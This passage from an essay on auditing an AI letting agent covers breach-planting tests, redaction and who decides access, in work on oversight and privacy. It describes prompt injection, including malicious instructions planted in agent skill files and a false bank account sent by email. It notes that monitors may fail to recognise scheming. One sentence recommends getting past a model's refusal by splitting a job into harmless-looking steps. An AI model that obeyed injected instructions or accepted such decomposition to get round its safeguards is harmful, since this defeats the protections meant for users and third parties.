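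Liu tested the rule on 79 invented scenarios, including some with unclear lists of participants or people prying into others' conversations. No forbidden fact entered a prompt, and the software fell back to public information in all 16 cases where it was meant to. Liu acknowledges that the lack of leaks is unsurprising, because the rule is a fixed comparison of two lists and can't leak if the lists are right. In practice, they may be wrong. For example, if the tenant's partner reads the same mailbox, the software will count two people as one.

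An outside auditor was not present at any of the original conversations, so the current rule would withhold everything but public entries. The office could add the auditor to the audience of particular entries for as long as an approval lasts. The software would then enforce tiers 4 and 5 before retrieval, including when the auditor uses an AI model to search the memory. Liu didn't design or test the rule for audits, and two of its features would cause problems for an auditor.

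If an agent condenses a month of correspondence with several tenants into one paragraph, no single audience is right for the whole summary, so Liu's system shows it only to the agent's owner. An auditor would have to work from the underlying entries, and couldn't check whether the agent had summarised them accurately unless someone approved access to all of them.

The other problem is that Liu's system returns "not found" for a direct lookup of a person or thing in the memory, whether the information is missing or forbidden. This prevents anyone from learning that a secret exists by asking about it, but an auditor checking whether the agent deleted an entry needs to distinguish the two cases. At tier 5, the software should return "withheld" for forbidden information and log that it did so.

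The rule also doesn't keep false information out of the memory. It limits a planted entry to those who took part in the conversation where the attacker planted it, but that includes the office, so a false bank account number sent by email would still reach the clerk who pays the plumber.

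## Testing whether the arrangement protects people and still catches misconduct

The letting office can count the records its reviewers open each month, but it can't count the breaches its monitor misses. If the monitor flags 18 of the 20 breaches, the other two are among 9,882 unflagged tasks, and a random sample of 500 of those has only about a one in ten chance of including either. The office can learn more, and expose fewer tenants, by planting breaches and counting how many the audit finds.

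The test needs to measure both how many planted breaches the audit catches and how many mentions people see that reveal a third party's identity. Both are needed because an auditor could do well on the first by reading everything, or on the second by reading nothing. The test should also count mentions of health separately, because a single total gives a plumber's phone number the same weight as a diagnosis.

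### Planted breaches and invented people

The office could run the test like this:

1. Someone outside the audit copies a past month's records and adds 200 invented tasks involving invented tenants, guarantors and plumbers. Half contain a breach, and each of the others is a matching task without one.
2. That person gives the outside approver a salted hash of the answer list, so that nobody can change the answers later.
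3. The monitor reads the whole copy, once in full and once redacted. Reviewers read only the invented tasks, with a different reviewer for each level of access, because someone who has seen the full record can't judge the redacted one afresh.
4. The reviewers hand in their findings before they see the answers.
5. The office counts the planted breaches caught and the clean tasks wrongly flagged. It works out how many real mentions each level would expose from the number of real tasks flagged.
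6. A separate team tries to identify the people in the redacted copies.

Reviewers don't read the real tasks during the test, because testing "read everything" would otherwise expose all 30,000 mentions of other people. The invented tasks also have to stay out of the agent's working memory, or the agent may treat them as real and, for example, try to pay a plumber who doesn't exist.

The test needs a hundred planted breaches, even in an office that has only 20 breaches a month, because a smaller test can't distinguish a good design from a mediocre one. If the audit catches 18 of 20 planted breaches, its true detection rate could be anywhere from about 68% to 99%. If it catches 90 of 100, the range narrows to about 82% to 95%.

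Security researchers have tested log review with planted attacks for years. To test *SLEUTH* (2018), which reconstructs attacks from computers' audit logs, a red team (people playing attackers) attacked a group of computers over several days while harmless activity continued. The researchers knew only the attackers' broad aims and had to report their findings before the red team released the answers. *Practical Machine Learning for Cloud Intrusion Detection* (2017) compares this approach with cheaper methods, such as writing fake entries straight into the stored data. It says red teams provide the best evidence, but warns that they are expensive and that identifying their sessions afterwards is very slow, even with careful notes.

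*Facade* (Kantchelian, Neo and colleagues, 2024) describes a test of the system of the same name, which Google uses to detect employees who misuse their access. Fifteen employees spent two weeks looking for sensitive information outside their own work, with a goal but no script. Facade ranked everyone at the company by how unusual their activity was. With a budget of ten investigations a day, it would have picked out three or four of the 15, assuming that investigators recognise an attacker whenever they look at one. Google accepts a low catch rate to avoid false alarms, since a false-alarm rate of 0.1% on ten million events a day would produce 10,000 alerts. The letting office can copy the method by fixing the number of records people may open and measuring how many breaches each design catches within that limit.

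A test may also fail to cause the breach it was designed to cause. To test *AgentSpy* (2026), a tool that monitors what an agent does on a computer, researchers planted malicious instructions in the files that tell agents how to do a task. The agent carried them out in 18 of 25 runs. Counting all 25 as breaches would have meant recording that the tool missed seven breaches that never happened. To prevent this, each scenario created a particular file once the malicious script ran. If the letting office tests its live agent, for example by emailing it hidden instructions, it needs a similar marker.

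### The team that tries to identify people

The UK regulator's *How do we ensure anonymisation is effective?* (ICO) recommends a "motivated intruder" test as a starting point. According to the law firm Boyes Turner, the test assumes that the intruder is reasonably competent, has resources such as the internet, and questions people who know the person they are trying to identify. In the letting office, a former clerk or a neighbour fits that description better than a professional hacker.

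Searching for real tenants would itself invade their privacy, so the team can instead look for the invented people, using an invented tenancy list. But invented people leave no traces on the web, so the office also needs staff volunteers who agree to appear in the records with their real jobs and histories. Some of the text should contain nicknames and misspellings, because *RAT-Bench* (2026) found that even the best redaction tools do poorly when people write identifying details in unusual ways. If a model refuses to help, the team should try splitting the job into harmless-looking steps, which Li found can get round the safeguards.

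An attacker's ability to link records matters as well as the ability to name people. Xu and colleagues tested whether an attacker could tell that two redacted traces concerned the same customer and data. Their score was how often a matching pair looked more alike than a non-matching pair, so guessing would give 0.5. Using the same codes across all the records gave a score of 1.0 in all three workflows. Using new codes for each run lowered the score to 0.5 in one workflow but only to 0.96 in another, even though the attacker's name search identified nobody.

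### When to repeat the test, and what should change

The office should run the full test before launch, once a year after that, and again whenever it changes the agent, the monitor, the redaction software or the log format. It should probably run the identification test twice a year, because attackers' tools improve and, as Wen and Li point out, records that look anonymous on release can become identifiable as other information accumulates. Planting five breaches a month in the reviewers' ordinary work would show whether they are still paying attention.

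The office should decide before each test which results would make it change the design. Xu and colleagues did this for their second repair program, deciding that a redaction method could lead to at most two fewer successful repairs than the full traces. Comparison facts led to three fewer, so they failed by one. Without a limit set in advance, that result would have been easy to call good enough.

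| Result | Change |
|---|---|
| The monitor misses more than 20% of planted breaches in full text | Improve the monitor or add exact field checks before giving people more access |
| Reviewers dismiss breaches in redacted copies that others catch in full ones | Use codes or comparison facts for that kind of breach, or open those records in full |
| The team names anyone whose health details are in the text | Stop releasing that kind of record until the redaction hides the details |
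| The monitor does as well on redacted text | Stop giving it the full text |

### Four designs for the letting office

The two measures make it possible to compare whole designs. The figures below rest on these assumptions:

- The month has 10,000 tasks with three mentions each, and 20 breaches.
- People recognise every breach in a record they open, redacted or not.
- With full text, the monitor flags 90% of breaches and 1% of other tasks, or 118 records.
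- With redacted text, it flags 75% of breaches and the same 1% of other tasks, or about 115 records.
- Redaction leaves 1% of mentions identifiable, and only those count as seen.
- Mentions that only software reads don't count.

| Design | What people read | Breaches caught | Mentions seen |
|---|---|---|---|
| Read everything | All 10,000 records in full | 20 | 30,000 |
| Open every flag | 118 records in full | 18 | About 354 |
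| Redacted only | About 115 redacted records | 15 | About 3 |
| Redacted first | 118 redacted records, 30 of them also in full | 18 | About 93 |

In the redacted-first design, the 30 full records are the 28 that can't be settled from the redacted copies and two dismissed cases that someone rereads as a check. They contain 90 mentions, and the other 88 records add $88 \times 3 \times 0.01 \approx 3$ more.

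The 75% figure is a guess, because nobody has measured this effect of redaction. The first row also overstates how many breaches a reader would catch, since someone who reads for a working year will miss some.

The designs are easier to compare by how many more mentions they expose for each extra breach they catch. Moving from redacted only to redacted first catches three more breaches and exposes 90 more mentions, or 30 per breach. Opening every flag exposes another 261 mentions and catches no more breaches. Reading everything catches the last two breaches and exposes about 14,800 more mentions for each.

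If the office is willing to expose up to 50 mentions to catch one more ordinary breach, redacted first is the best choice. The next table changes one assumption at a time and shows breaches caught, then mentions seen.

| Changed assumption | Open every flag | Redacted only | Redacted first | Best choice |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Redaction leaves 10% of mentions identifiable | 18; 354 | 15; 34 | 18; 116 | Redacted first |
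| Readers can identify half the people whose names are gone | 18; 354 | 15; 174 | 18; 223 | Redacted first |
| Reviewers wrongly dismiss a third of the breaches in redacted copies | 18; 354 | 10; 3 | 12; 93 | Open every flag |
| The monitor does as well on redacted text | 18; 354 | 18; 4 | 18; 93 | Redacted only |

The redacted-only design never becomes the most intrusive, however poor the redaction, but poor redaction removes the reason for choosing it. If readers could identify everyone despite the redaction, the office would expose only about nine fewer mentions of people than under the redacted-first design, and it would still miss three more breaches.

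Two assumptions can change which design is best. If the monitor catches 17 or more breaches in redacted text, opening full records catches at most one more while exposing about 90 mentions of other people, so the redacted-only design is better. If reviewers wrongly dismiss six or more of the 18 flagged breaches because the redacted copy looks innocent, opening the full record for every flag becomes worth the exposure.

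Whether auditors can still catch misconduct in redacted records will probably depend on what they are checking. Nian and colleagues could tell which agent wrote a passage about as well after redaction as before, but the program that Xu and colleagues used missed every wrong-customer fault after pattern-based redaction. The office could therefore audit authorship from redacted text alone and open full records when a reference may have gone to the wrong tenant.

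### Rare catastrophes and common minor faults

The limit of 50 mentions suits an ordinary breach. Let $V$ be the number of mentions the office would expose to catch one more breach of a given kind. Opening a record with three mentions is then worthwhile if the chance $p$ that it contains such a breach satisfies

$$p > \frac{3}{V}$$

With $V = 50$, the chance that a record contains a breach must exceed 6%. The rate among flagged records is well above this, at 15% (18 of 118). Only about one in 4,900 unflagged records contains a breach, which is far below the threshold.

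Suppose a tenant has fled a violent partner and the agent might send someone her new address, which could get her killed. If the office set $V$ at 30,000, a record would be worth opening at a risk of one in 10,000. A random sample would almost certainly miss the one case that matters. But the breach can occur only in tasks that handle a protected address. If there are 40 of those a month, reviewers can read them all and see about 120 mentions, without opening the other 9,960.

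At the other extreme, the agent might get tenants' titles wrong in 1,000 tasks, such as by writing "Mr" instead of "Dr". The office needs to know how often this happens and why. It can learn both from a count and a few redacted examples, so finding every error would not help.

Planted cases matter most for catastrophic breaches, because real ones are too rare to test the monitor. IT Brief UK reported that OpenAI's internal monitor had raised no top-severity alerts. This could mean that no agent schemed or that the monitor can't recognise scheming, and only a deliberate test can help distinguish the two.

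A large enough $V$ would justify reading anything. An overseer who cites a possible catastrophe to justify wider access should therefore have to name the breach, list the tasks in which it could happen, and show that wider access catches more planted examples of it.

### Privacy as an excuse to keep overseers out

An organisation can use privacy as an excuse to avoid scrutiny. In August 2021, Facebook cut off researchers at New York University's Ad Observatory and suggested that a privacy settlement with the US Federal Trade Commission had required it to do so. The settlement allowed exceptions for good-faith research in the public interest, and Facebook later acknowledged that its explanation was inaccurate. Samuel Levine, then acting head of the commission's consumer protection bureau, wrote to Mark Zuckerberg that he hoped the company was not using privacy "as a pretext to advance other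 aims".

*Privacy Pretexts*, a law review article, finds the same pattern among banks that cite their customers' privacy to withhold files from a financial regulator. The article says such claims usually contain some truth. The records do hold customers' data, so an overseer can't dismiss the objection just because it is convenient for the bank.

In the copyright case against OpenAI, the publishers say excessive redaction had a similar effect. According to The New York Times' *NYT Motion for Sanctions v. OpenAI* (2026), OpenAI first delivered the chat logs with more than 19 billion redactions, over 1,000 per conversation. The filing quotes the judge as saying the added redactions had left the data "unusable". OpenAI delivered a version with fewer redactions in January 2026, a week before the deadline for gathering evidence. O'Brien and Noveck (2026) report in *News outlets urge judge to sanction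 OpenAI in high-stakes AI copyright fight* that OpenAI's spokesman called the allegations false and said the publishers were trying to invade the privacy of people with no part in the case.

The parties could settle part of such a dispute without establishing anyone's motives by testing the redaction software. They could add 100 invented conversations that reproduce known articles, run the software, and check how many of those conversations a reader can still find. If the number is close to zero, the redaction is destroying evidence.

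If the letting office objects on privacy grounds, the auditor should offer a narrower method, such as comparison facts or a supervised reading. An office that cares about its tenants can accept one of these or propose another. If it rejects every alternative and suggests none of its own, the auditor has good reason to doubt that tenants' privacy is the real concern.

### Safety as an excuse for surveillance

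The opposite abuse occurs when a search for the agent's misconduct turns into surveillance of the people around it. Research on detecting malicious employees shows how easily ordinary speech becomes evidence. *Audit-LLM* (2024), which uses language models to review staff activity logs, gives an example in which the system calls an employee malicious on the grounds of frequent logins, an executable download and an email expressing dissatisfaction with the job. *OrgForge-IT* (2026), a collection of artificial company records for testing such systems, includes "sentiment drift" among its planted warning signs. Its software adds passive-aggressive phrases to the messages of disgruntled employees.

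Most people who complain about their jobs steal nothing. Defenders of these systems can reply that resentment sometimes precedes theft, and that *Audit-LLM* combines it with other evidence. In the letting office, however, the same approach could flag a clerk for grumbling about the manager or tenants for organising against a rent increase, neither of which is misconduct by the agent.

Google's Facade shows that a security monitor can work without reading the content of documents. It looks at who opens them and whom those people work with. Kantchelian and colleagues exclude private meetings, personal accounts and general browsing. They publish the method inside the company and check that the results don't over-represent certain categories of employee. Staff may still dislike software that tracks whom they work and meet with, and Google could lift these limits.

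An auditor of the agent should start from something the agent did and work back to the instruction behind it. If a clerk told the agent to email the arrears report to a competitor, this will lead the auditor to the clerk. The auditor should not start by searching the clerk's messages in case something turns up. The office can check for this abuse by planting harmless complaints from invented clerks and tenants. If the monitor flags them, it is monitoring people rather than the agent.

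### Who should decide, and who speaks for third parties

Each party that might decide has an interest in the answer. The office may want to hide embarrassing mistakes, the provider may want data to improve its product, and the auditor's work is easier with more access. A judge is more neutral. In *Discoverability of AI Data*, Susskind (2026) explains that the court in the OpenAI case applied the same tests of relevance and proportionality to both sides. OpenAI's logs passed, but the Times's own AI logs failed because the court didn't consider them relevant to the main issue and estimated that reviewing the more than 80,000 entries would take the Times over 1,300 hours.

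The office can use the same two tests and get figures for both from the planted breaches. But a court mostly hears from the parties, so ChatGPT's users had to rely on OpenAI to argue for their privacy, and the company had its own reasons for withholding the logs.

User consent doesn't give third parties a say either. MediaPost's *OpenAI Pushes Judge To Throw Out Privacy Suit* (2026) reports that, in a separate privacy case, OpenAI argued that a user's claims must fail because she had accepted its terms. Users dispute how much they have agreed to. Law360's *OpenAI Users Say 'Strangers' Review Millions Of Private Chats* describes a proposed class action alleging that outside companies review conversations without consent. The tenant's position is simpler because she never accepted the provider's terms.

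European law gives the people recorded some representation. Under Article 35 of the GDPR, an organisation that plans a high-risk use of personal data must first assess its impact and, where appropriate, seek the views of the people concerned or their representatives. Article 80 lets a person authorise a non-profit body to bring a complaint on their behalf. However, the words "where appropriate" give an organisation wide discretion to consult nobody, and a complaint usually comes after the harm.

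The letting office could ask a tenants' association to appoint a representative, who would see the test results and monthly counts but no records, and could object before the office widened access. The representative should also help to set $V$, because tenants lose privacy when people read the records and are harmed when the agent sends their references to strangers. Tenants may well accept more access than a privacy specialist would, or less than the auditor wants.

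A tenants' association doesn't represent plumbers or guarantors, let alone the daughter in the chemotherapy email. The office could give its data protection adviser a written duty to argue for these people whenever someone proposes more access, and require the manager to answer in writing. This is weak representation because the office pays the adviser, so the tenants' representative should receive copies of the argument and the answer.
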